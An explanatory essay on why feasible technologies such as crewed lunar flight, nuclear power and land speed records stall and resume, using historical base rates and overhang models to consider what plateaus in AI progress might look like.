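# Why Feasible Technologies Stall and Resume, and What That Says About AI Plateaus

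## What it means for a feasible technology to stall

Some technologies stop improving for years or decades, or fall out of use, even though people still know how to build them. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, made its last commercial flight in 2003. Historians have long studied such cases one at a time. More recently, forecasters have begun collecting them to judge whether progress in artificial intelligence might stall in the same way, and what would follow if it stalled and then resumed.

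Optical fibre and nuclear power stopped advancing for different reasons. The capacity of fibre-optic cables, which carry data as light through glass, rose along a steady trend for years and then levelled off. Most generations of cable needed one large design change, but the fourth needed three to work at the same time, so it came late. Once it arrived, capacity climbed quickly back to the old trend. American nuclear plants grew steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation sharply raised the cost of new reactors, even though engineers still knew how to build the cheaper kind. Advocates of nuclear power argue that lighter rules could bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, about a tenth of what they are now. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, discusses both cases and draws on a review of several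 hundred graphs of technical progress.

### Measures and causes

A technology is feasible if someone has made it work at least once, even if it is unprofitable or illegal. By this definition, crewed lunar flight became feasible in the 1960s, but a fusion power station that sells electricity is not yet feasible.

A stall, or plateau, is a period of years in which a chosen measure of a technology stops improving, or its use stops growing. Whether a technology appears to have stalled can depend on the measure. A frontier measure tracks the best performance anyone has ever reached, and a use measure tracks how much people use the technology or what it costs them. Between 1939 and 1963, cars plateaued on a frontier measure while their use grew. The land speed record, the highest speed any vehicle has reached over a measured kilometre or mile, stopped rising when the Second World War began. Nobody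 broke it until 1947, and large gains came only from 1963. Over the same twenty-four years, the car industry had a long boom, and the number of cars on American roads more than doubled.

A stall is internal when it comes from the technology's own technical difficulty, as with the fibre cables, and external when it comes from money, demand, war or law, as with the reactors. (AI Impacts calls these endogenous and exogenous pauses.) A rough test is whether the builders would have known what to do next if someone had given them money and freedom to proceed. Often they would have known only in part, and the cause of a stall can also change midway. War stopped the record cars, but the plateau continued after the war ended in 1945. The cars next needed a jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958, and hardly anyone had a strong reason to hurry. AI Impacts suggests that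 if the record had mattered more to anyone, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and shortened the plateau.

The distinction matters for AI because people use "plateau" for both kinds of stall. Researchers might run out of methods that work, which would be an internal stall. Governments or companies might also agree to pause some part of AI development, which would be an external one.

### The simplest model of an overhang

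An input is something a technology depends on that can improve separately, as the jet engine was for the record cars. Aircraft makers went on improving engines while the cars stood idle. Improvements like these create an overhang, which is the gap between what a stalled technology does and what it could quickly do with the inputs now available. Catch-up growth is faster-than-usual progress after a stall, back towards the old trend. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

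A very simple model shows how large an overhang could be. Let performance be the product of two quantities:

performance = design quality × input quality

Suppose that all work on the technology stops for T years, while the input, which other industries also want, keeps improving by a fraction g each year. Performance stands still, because nobody is fitting the new input into the old design. When work resumes, the builders can do that at once, and performance can jump by a factor of

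(1 + g)^T

As a hypothetical example, a machine scores 100 when work on it stops, and its parts then improve by 20% a year for five years. The parts end up about 2.5 times as good (1.2^5), so the first machine built with up-to-date parts scores about 250.

Suppose the designers had also been improving their side by 10% a year before the stall. Performance was then growing by a factor of 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 a year, and without the stall the score would have reached about 400 after five more years. The jump to 250 recovers only part of that lost progress, because the rest would have come from design work that nobody did. At the old pace, the jump would have taken a little over three years. In this model, the jump can never be worth more years of progress than the stall lasted, provided the input improves no faster than it did before. A jump worth several decades of progress therefore requires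 either a stall of several decades or an input that improves faster during the stall.

The real jump could be smaller than the formula gives, for several reasons. One is that the formula assumes the input keeps improving at the same pace. That was a safe assumption for jet engines, because record cars were a negligible part of their market. AI Impacts doubts that it would hold for AI, whose developers are among the main buyers of the chips they depend on. If those developers stopped buying, chipmakers would have less reason to improve the chips. In the invented example, if growth fell from 20% to 10% during the stall, the jump would shrink from 2.5 to 1.6.

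Another assumption, that doubling the input doubles performance, is badly wrong for a fast car. Air resistance makes the power the car needs rise with roughly the cube of its speed, so an engine 2.5 times as powerful makes it only about 36% faster. New inputs can also require new designs. Building a jet car takes more than putting a jet engine in an old record car, because someone also has to work out how to keep it on the ground.

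### Why a forecaster would look at other technologies

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If eight out of forty comparable technologies had stalled for a decade or more (again, invented numbers), the base rate would be one in five. A forecaster would start from that rate and adjust it for the specifics of the current case.

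Other technologies can help us think about AI plateaus because they at least provide finished examples. AI has only one history, with a few earlier slumps, and a graph of its recent progress contains very little information about how often such graphs flatten.

Arguments about AI have long used this method. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on how the technology would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention giving people a place to start on the next. Yudkowsky thought the comparison would fail once a machine could improve its own design. Forethought, a research organisation, has since described a version of that possibility in which AI systems find software improvements that make them much more capable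 on the hardware they already have. Such progress would not require new factories. The historical base rate is a weaker guide to AI to the extent that AI systems contribute to their own research, which fibre cables and reactors did not do.

The other difficulty is choosing the reference class. Land speed records were a rich person's hobby, in which even the most expensive cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and they may not belong in the same set as an industry that governments regard as strategic. Fame also distorts the sample. People remember Apollo and Concorde because they stopped, and a list of famous stalls leaves out the technologies that carried on, so it can't show how often technologies stall.

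### Compute and algorithms

When the model is applied to AI, the input is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Compute depends on how many chips a developer can afford and how good they are. Most of the compute behind a new AI model goes into training runs, long computations that adjust billions of internal numbers until the AI model predicts its data well. Running the finished AI model takes more compute for as long as it is in use.

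Design corresponds roughly to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance for less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, expresses this as a "compute-equivalent gain", where a gain of two means the new method reaches the same result with half the compute. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes a gain of two, and occasionally a gain of ten.

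In AI, the two factors are not independent. In Epoch AI's small-scale experiment, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Other methods can give gains of ten to fifty times or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them. A stall during which chips kept improving could therefore end in a larger jump than (1 + g)^T, since the extra compute would also make some known but unused methods worth using. But a long halt to big training runs could equally leave researchers unable to find such methods, and design would then fall further behind than the model allows.

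### Two meanings of "overhang"

The idea of an overhang entered the AI debate well before anyone seriously proposed a pause, and at first it concerned an internal stall. In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. Sandberg summarized it on his blog in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), and the conference paper is *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010).

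AI optimists often argue that computers as powerful as the brain will be cheap within a few decades, that human-level AI will follow soon afterwards, and that such AI will then improve itself very rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". Sandberg thought the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI was the doubtful one. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights, which do not come ten times sooner when ten times as many people look for them.

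What happens next depends on whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If it is hardware, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for running copies. If it is software, hardware will keep getting cheaper while people search for the right program, and whoever finds it can immediately run many copies or run it very fast. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He concluded that if AI came late, it would probably also come suddenly, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

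Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, presented the same idea to general philosophy readers as "computing overhang", and imagined AI copies that soon outnumbered people and ran thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes the same situation, in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone has written the software.

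Computer chess is a small example of a feasible technology stalling. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post by hippke, reports that the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. So the hardware for world-class chess was on sale three years before Deep Blue's victory, but a good enough program did not yet exist. The result does not carry over neatly to modern AI, since hippke found that chess programs built on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, lose more playing strength on slow hardware.

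Discussions of overhang later shifted from running finished models to training bigger ones. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, another forum post, written when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, warned that large companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful but had not noticed that doing so would be profitable, so projects a hundred times larger might be only months away. In the debate about pauses, "overhang" means the unused capacity for training that builds up when chips improve but the law forbids larger training runs. A comment on the AI Impacts blog noted that the older sense, in which running a finished model takes little compute, had become less common.

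"Capability overhang" means something different. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the phrase to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that users would discover it, along with the possible misuses, over the following years. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the phrase in a more commercial sense, for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. Among people who paid for the same ChatGPT plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19% had never tried its data analysis. OpenAI concedes that the sevenfold figure compares some users with others and does not measure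 how far anyone falls short of what the model could do.

OpenAI also has products to sell. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presents the gap as a reason for governments to work with the company. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that most people have not yet found much use for the product.

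Whatever its cause, this overhang is a gap between a frontier measure and a use measure, and people can close it without new chips or training runs. If the best AI models stopped improving tomorrow, their use could keep growing for years.

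## How often technologies stall, and for how long

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) contains eleven data series, each following one measure of one technology for between 25 and 120 years. Some come from Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), the rest from AI Impacts' own research on sudden jumps in progress. Jeffrey Heninger, who compiled the page, divided the series into 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

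The fuel efficiency of the average farm tractor improved from 1920 to 1940, then stayed flat until the data end in 1970. The efficiency of steam power stations stalled from 1933 to 1938, from 1943 to 1948, and from 1960 until the data end in 1970. Lasers raised the record for the most intense artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in sixteen years, but the record then stayed the same from 1976 to 1995. The record for the highest altitude reached by a person did not rise from 1935 to 1951, or from 1970 to at least August 2023.

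AI Impacts did no statistical analysis. Heninger marked the plateaus by eye, and another reader might have marked them differently. Two of the 18 plateaus are periods when the record energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly, for 5 years from 1935 and for 20 years from 1960.

### From a count to a yearly rate

To get a rate, divide the number of stalls by the number of years in which a stall could have begun. A technology that has already stalled cannot start to stall, so only years of progress count. There were about 460 of them (23 periods averaging 20 years), and 18 stalls in 460 years is 0.039 a year, or about 4%. If a stall is equally likely to begin in any year of progress, the chance that one begins within t years is

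1 − e^(−0.039t)

This gives 18% for five years and 32% for ten.

With only eighteen stalls, the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 2.3% to 6.2% a year, which puts the chance of a stall within ten years between 21% and 46%. Counting the two accelerator slowdowns as progress lowers the estimate to 3.3% a year, or 28% over ten years. The range also assumes that stalls occur independently, but some did not. Four of the eighteen began between 1939 and 1943, when the war was changing research priorities.

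Fourteen of the 18 stalls lasted ten years or more, and the median was 18 years. Several were still going when the data ended, so their recorded lengths are minimums. Stalls take up about 45% of all the years in the collection.

### Problems with the figure

AI Impacts published the collection as a set of examples of progress stopping, so it leaves out technologies that never stalled. If there were also eleven technologies that each improved for 42 years (the average amount of progress per series) without stalling, the number of stalls would stay at 18 while the years of progress doubled to 920. The rate would fall to about 2% a year, or an 18% chance of a stall over ten years. The number of missing series is unknown, so the size of this correction is a guess.

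The collection also misses short stalls, which biases it in the opposite direction. It includes no plateau shorter than five years, and a two-year pause is hard to see on a graph covering a century. Finer data show many pauses. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors to track 204 capabilities of electronic components year by year. For each capability, they measured the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached, and counted an advance whenever that level beat its previous best by more than about 26%. They found 270 advances in 2,449 years of observations, or about one every nine years per capability. In a hand-picked set of 29 capabilities, 49 of the 63 bursts of advance lasted a single year.

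The threshold makes components look more stagnant than they are, since one that improved by a steady 20% every year would never register an advance. But M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at the three years beginning with each advance, and on average 79% of that period's gain came in the first year. The method also inflates this share, because each window starts in a year picked for its large gain, though components still seem to improve in bursts.

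Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because the amount of work that goes into a technology each year can change enormously. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that research effort was rising across a range of industries while each researcher achieved less. In its best-known example, the number of transistors on a chip, the same percentage growth each year took a rising number of researchers, an eighteenfold increase since 1971 according to a Slate Star Codex post on the paper. Agricultural research, by contrast, held roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, according to the OECD. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year over that period, from roughly 100 to 150, so their percentage growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1%. Smooth exponential growth often depends on a growing workforce, and it can flatten simply because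 the workforce stops growing.

If stalls depend on the amount of work done rather than the number of years passed, a field that does three ordinary years' work in one would stall three times as often. Its annual chance of a stall would rise from 4% to 12%, and its ten-year chance from 32% to about 69%. Each stall would also last about seven years instead of 21, so the field would still spend about 45% of its time stalled. This applies only to stalls that more work can end, not to those caused by a war or a ban.

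### Steps and waits

Business researchers have studied the same subject because companies must choose which rival technologies to back. The usual belief was that performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the technology matures. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in 2005 on 14 technologies in four markets. As M'Hamdi and Jeong summarise the result, performance rose in steps separated by intervals of little improvement, rather than along a single S. Some pairs of rival technologies overtook each other several times and others never did, whereas the S-curve theory predicted exactly one crossing.

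Sood and Tellis then worked with two statisticians to build a forecasting model on this idea, called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) uses data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. The data cover 804 technology-years, each of which is one technology observed for one year. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Any improvement counted as a step, however small.

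The model treats both the size of each step and the wait before it as random. The expected step is

expected step = M × φ × e^(rT + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + …)

M is the same for all technologies, φ is a scale specific to each technology, T is the wait before the step, and the Ys are other factors, such as the number of rival technologies and when this one came on the market. If r is positive, longer waits bring larger steps. The formula for the expected wait has the same form, with the size of the last step in place of T.

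Nobody knows a technology's own scale in advance, so the model estimates it from the technology's record and from the records of all the others. Leaving out the other factors, the forecast of the next wait works out as a weighted average:

next wait = w × (this technology's average wait so far) + (1 − w) × (typical wait across technologies)

w = Kn / (Kn + a − 1)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken, and K and a are constants fitted to the whole data set. K is larger when waits are regular, and a is larger when technologies resemble one another. For a new technology, n and w are zero, so the forecast is the typical wait. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the forecast comes to depend mostly on the technology's own history.

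To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each technology's record, fitted the model to the rest, and compared its forecasts with what had happened. They did the same for eight other methods, including a smooth exponential like Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), three kinds of S-curve, and a naive forecast that performance would not change. Without the extra factors, the median error of Step And Wait was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 22%. The naive forecast was close behind at 0.24 (27%), and the exponential was much less accurate at 0.45 (57%). Over five years, then, assuming that a technology would stand still was more accurate than assuming that it would keep growing smoothly. With the extra factors, the error of Step And Wait fell to 0.13, against 0.30 for the best of the others, though on a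 second measure, percentage error, it only tied with three of them.

Typical steps and waits varied a great deal between technologies:

| Technology | Average step | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% better | 19.7 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 31% better | 14.0 |
| LED lamps | 40% better | 3.6 |
| Optical storage | 3.6 times as good | 10.8 |
| Magnetic storage | 42% better | 1.3 |
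| Fibre-optic data transfer | 8.9 times as good | 1.9 |

The median technology went about four and a half years without improving, then improved by about 70%. Only four of the 25 technologies had average waits of ten years or more, and three of those four were kinds of lamp. Most of these waits are too short to have shown up as plateaus on the AI Impacts graphs.

Sood and colleagues also found that, after controlling for other factors, each extra year in a technology's average past wait went with a next step about 8% larger (in logarithms). Without those controls, longer waits went with somewhat smaller steps across the 25 technologies (a correlation of −0.32). Incandescent lamps, for example, had long waits and small steps. A long wait therefore does not by itself mean that a large step will follow, and separate evidence is needed to show whether stalls end in jumps.

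### How long a stall has left to run

In the AI Impacts collection, the age of a plateau hardly helps predict how much longer it will last. Plateaus that reached five years lasted about 16 more on average, those that reached ten lasted about 15 more, and those that reached twenty lasted about 14 more. The true figures are higher, because some plateaus had not ended. In the electronics data, too, the time since the last advance made no detectable difference to the chance of another, once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall pace.

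By contrast, the waits between records have a heavy tail in all nine record-setting systems in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which include superconducting materials, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. Most waits are short, and a few are extremely long. The chance of a wait of length w falls roughly as w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. Under such a law, the longer a wait has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If γ is 3, the expected remaining wait is as long as the wait so far, and if γ is 2.5, it is twice as long.

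These waits are measured in attempts, though, and the same number of attempts can take a decade in one field and a month in another. A heavy tail in attempts doesn't necessarily mean a heavy tail in years, particularly if a long wait attracts more people to the problem. Eighteen plateaus are also too few to tell the two patterns apart.

### Steady exponentials

Other research on similar data has found steady improvement. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the unit costs of 62 technologies, with records 10 to 39 years long. It used hindcasting, which means forecasting later costs using only the data up to some past date, then scoring the result. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed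 percentage each year, was close behind.

The two laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially, so total output grew predictably with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. We therefore can't tell from the cost records whether it is better to measure a stall's length in years or in effort. That would take data on a technology whose production fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had almost none.

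The errors were substantial. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, within a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

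log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the long-run trend, and the noise has a standard deviation K. Each year's shock is permanent, because next year starts from wherever the cost has got to. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the typical error is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks piling up, and the other from having the trend slightly wrong.

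Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The model fitted well once corrected for this. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, as undetected stalls would cause, though there are few data at that range. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, the corrected model gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

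Technical performance shows the same regularity as cost. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 technological domains, and in every one performance improved close to exponentially over time. The rates differ widely, from 3% to 65% a year according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016).

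Estimates of how often a technology goes ten years without improving differ widely. In Farmer and Lafond's corrected model, the chance is less than 1% for a technology whose costs fall 10% a year with the usual amount of noise, assuming the trend is known. For solar panels, which are noisier than most, it is about 6%. In the AI Impacts collection, about a quarter of all ten-year stretches lie entirely inside a plateau.

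### Why the two literatures disagree

Some of the gap comes from what the cost studies left out. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. That filter makes sense in a study of improvement, but it removes any technology that stalled for the whole of its record. Not all 13 had stalled. Brazilian ethanol got about 5% cheaper a year, but too erratically to pass the test. The records are also short, often only 15 or 20 years. A 15-year record can't show a 21-year stall as a pause between two periods of progress. It shows a technology that doesn't improve, which the test excludes. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of price and production data, which tends to exclude anything that people stopped making.

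The AI Impacts collection overrepresents stalls and the cost databases underrepresent them, so neither is a fair sample of technology in general. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) point out that reliable measurements exist for only a little over 30 technological domains, which cover less than 15% of American patents. Hardly anyone has made such measurements in software or clinical medicine.

The two sides also describe the same events differently. Solar panel prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, when material costs pushed them up, and later came back down. Someone identifying plateaus by eye would probably mark one there. The random walk model treats the episode as a run of bad noise, which makes K larger and the forecast less certain. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, and argue only that the breaks are not large or common enough to ruin forecasts overall.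 A method that forecasts well on average can still be no help with the minority of technologies that stall for a decade.

Probably the most important difference is how much each graph lumps together. Sood and colleagues followed each kind of lamp separately, and incandescent and gas-discharge lamps went well over a decade, on average, between improvements. Basnet and Magee define a domain as everything that uses a given body of knowledge to perform a given function. Its trend covers a series of designs, so it can keep rising when one design reaches its limit and another replaces it. Sahal's similar explanation for plateaus, which AI Impacts repeats, is that engineers refine a basic design until they have the best version of it, and progress resumes when a new one arrives. Magee and colleagues conclude that a steady exponential is the better description when the data come from various designs.

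A single product can also improve smoothly even though its parts improve in jumps. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each of which affects several others. In the model, engineers try random changes and keep those that lower the cost. Any one component may go a long time without improving, but the total cost falls smoothly, and more slowly the more the components depend on one another.

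The 4% rate therefore suits a narrow measure, such as one record or one design. Even there it is probably too high, because of how AI Impacts chose its series. Decade-long stalls have been much rarer in the overall performance of a field where one design can replace another. Farmer and Lafond's model suggests a chance of a few per cent or less, which is probably too low because of what they excluded.

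Computer processors have followed both patterns at once. Their clock frequency and their speed on a single task have stopped rising or now rise much more slowly, as *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes, but the number of transistors on a chip has kept rising because manufacturers put more cores (separate processing units) on each one. Programs that can divide their work among many cores have therefore kept getting faster, while those that must work one step at a time have nearly stopped speeding up.

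## Crewed lunar flight: a stall when the political purpose ended

Processors kept improving on some measures after stalling on others, but crewed lunar flight stopped entirely. Six American crews landed on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. Nobody went near it again until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around it. The longest plateau in the AI Impacts collection, 53 years without a new altitude record, reflects the same stall. In those decades the farthest anyone got from Earth was 870 miles, compared with 239,000 miles to the Moon, according to a 2025 Big Think essay by Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic.

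### One customer and one goal

The American government was the only buyer of lunar flights, and its one reason for wanting them was to beat the Soviet Union. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project that the United States could win, and in May he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. In a private meeting that the White House taped in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the country shouldn't be spending so much except to beat the Russians, because he was "not that interested in space".

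Because of the deadline, NASA in 1962 chose the plan that looked quickest. A single Saturn V rocket would send a capsule and a small lander to the Moon, and the crew would discard nearly all of the hardware along the way. Assembling the spacecraft in Earth orbit would probably have taken longer, but it might have left something like a space station behind.

NASA spent $25.8 billion on Apollo, or about $298 billion in 2024 dollars. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, calculated the total from old budget documents, using NASA's own inflation index. His total for the whole lunar effort, including the robotic probes and the earlier Gemini flights on which astronauts practised docking, is $326 billion. From 1961 to 1972, Apollo alone cost an average of $24 billion a year in 2019 dollars, which the Planetary Society notes is more than NASA's entire 2019 budget.

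### Cuts before the first landing

NASA's share of federal spending rose from under 1% in 1961 to a peak of about 4.4% in 1966. By the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 1969, three weeks before the first landing, the share had nearly halved, to 2.3%. It fell below 1% in 1975 and is now under 0.4%.

Some of that early fall in spending would have happened anyway, because such a programme spends most while it is building factories and testing designs. The government's decisions not to buy more rockets or fund most of the proposed new projects are better evidence that it had lost interest. In August 1968, before any crew had flown in an Apollo spacecraft, Webb limited production of the Saturn V to the fifteen already on order. A year later a White House task force proposed a space station, a Moon base and a crewed flight to Mars, and President Nixon turned most of it down.

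NASA then began canceling missions. In January 1970 it dropped Apollo 20 to free that mission's rocket for Skylab, a space station, and in September it dropped two more landings. The September cuts saved only around $40 million, since NASA had already paid for the rockets and spacecraft. The last Saturn V to fly launched Skylab in 1973, and the last of the smaller Saturn IBs flew in 1975, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The two unused Saturn Vs went to museums.

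Few voters objected when the lunar flights ended. The historian Roger Launius collected polls from the 1960s and found that 45% to 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost in only one poll, taken around the first landing.

This stall was almost entirely external. The builders knew what to do next and already had most of the equipment for three more landings.

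### What decayed and what improved

The plans for the Saturn V survive, despite a popular story that NASA lost them, but they never contained everything the builders knew. Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart a stored F-1, the rocket's main engine, and found that the original welders and machinists had made adjustments by hand that the drawings did not show. The engineers could scan the parts and fire some of them again, but building the same engine would have meant relearning the craft and finding new suppliers for parts that nobody had made in forty years.

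It is harder to say how much of the later trouble came from this kind of forgetting. FLYING's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon* describes an audit that blamed delays to a new upper stage on Boeing's mismanagement, poor quality control and inexperienced workforce. Boeing had built the first stage of the Saturn V at the same New Orleans plant in the 1960s. But the Space Shuttle, which took astronauts into low Earth orbit, flew until 2011, so there was also more recent experience to lose. The launch site's facilities are also decades old, and NASA's auditors think they need $1 billion of upgrades to handle the planned lunar missions, as Dinner (2026) reports in *NASA's aging infrastructure can't handle Artemis launches without $1 billion in upgrades*.

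The United States kept flying people after Apollo. *Costs of US piloted programs*, in The Space Review, puts US spending on human spaceflight at $486 billion in 2010 dollars over 57 years, and most of those years came after Apollo. The later money went to the Shuttle and the International Space Station, neither of which could take anyone to the Moon.

The technologies needed for a lunar mission improved at very different rates. Apollo's onboard computer had about four kilobytes of working memory, and any modern phone has more than a million times as much. Launch costs did not improve for decades. Scholl puts the Shuttle at $1.5 billion a launch in today's dollars, or roughly $55,000 per kilogram with a full load, which he considers barely better than Apollo. Other estimates put the Shuttle's cost per kilogram considerably above the Saturn V's. Lunar mission planners had no cheap launches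 until the 2010s, when SpaceX's Falcon 9, with its reusable first stage, cut costs about tenfold.

Rocket engines hardly improved at all, and the physics of rockets limits what better engines could have done:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon takes about 3.1 kilometres per second of extra speed. The Saturn V's upper-stage engine had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second, so each tonne sent towards the Moon, including the empty rocket stage, required about 2.1 tonnes in Earth orbit. The upper stage of NASA's current Moon rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, which lowers the requirement to about 2.0 tonnes. Half a century of engine development therefore reduced the mass needed in Earth orbit for this part of the trip by about 6%.

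### The American return

Two presidents tried to restart lunar flight before it resumed. Congress never funded the elder George Bush's 1989 plan. His son's 2004 plan aimed for a landing by 2020, but the Obama administration cancelled it in 2010 after an expert panel judged that it could not succeed on its budget. Congress kept its capsule, Orion, and ordered a new rocket to carry it, the Space Launch System (SLS), whose main engines and boosters were derived from the Shuttle's. In December 2017 President Trump signed the directive that began the present programme, Artemis, and the White House later set 2024 as the landing date.

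Auditors doubted that date by late 2021, according to Euronews' *Moon landing delayed by 'several years,' says NASA watchdog* (2021). Artemis I flew without a crew in November 2022, travelling 40,000 miles past the far side of the Moon and back, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2026). Artemis II took four astronauts round the Moon in April 2026 but, unlike Apollo 8 in December 1968, did not enter lunar orbit.

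In February 2026 NASA redesigned the rest of the programme. Artemis III, originally planned as the landing, is now a rehearsal in Earth orbit, where Orion will dock with two competing landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA expects to fly it in the summer of 2027 and to land people on Artemis IV in 2028 (ABC News, *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts*, 2026). In September Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, told staff that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026).

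The auditors expected Artemis to have cost more than $93 billion by the end of 2025. They estimated that each of the first four launches of SLS and Orion would cost at least $4.2 billion, on top of $42 billion for development (Columbia Gorge News repeats these figures). Reusing Shuttle parts did not make the rocket cheap or quick to build. The contracts for its engines and boosters ran $6 billion over budget, and the auditors criticised both the inherited design and the cost-plus terms, under which NASA reimburses a contractor's costs and adds a fee (Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending* summarises the audit).

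The redesign cancelled or repurposed four systems: a more powerful upper stage, an adapter to sit above it, a second launch tower, and a cabin for a space station in lunar orbit. Their combined contract value had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, and their delivery dates had slipped by up to seven years, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026).

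Apollo's engineers would have been familiar with nearly all the difficulties that caused this. NASA ordered the launch tower before it had settled the design of the upper stage that required it. It kept a launch date for the cabin that several analyses gave less than a 1% chance of being met. Then a subcontractor found corrosion throughout the cabin's structure. The auditors also blame NASA's changes of plan, and contractors who underestimated the work or could not produce a believable schedule.

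### China's programme

China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and has said since 2023 that it will put people on the Moon before 2030. Smith (2026) sets out the schedule in *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon*. The crew capsule, Mengzhou, is due to fly in Earth orbit in 2027, and the lander, Lanyue, is due to make an uncrewed landing in 2028. The two spacecraft are due to fly the whole mission without a crew in 2029, followed by the crewed landing by 2030.

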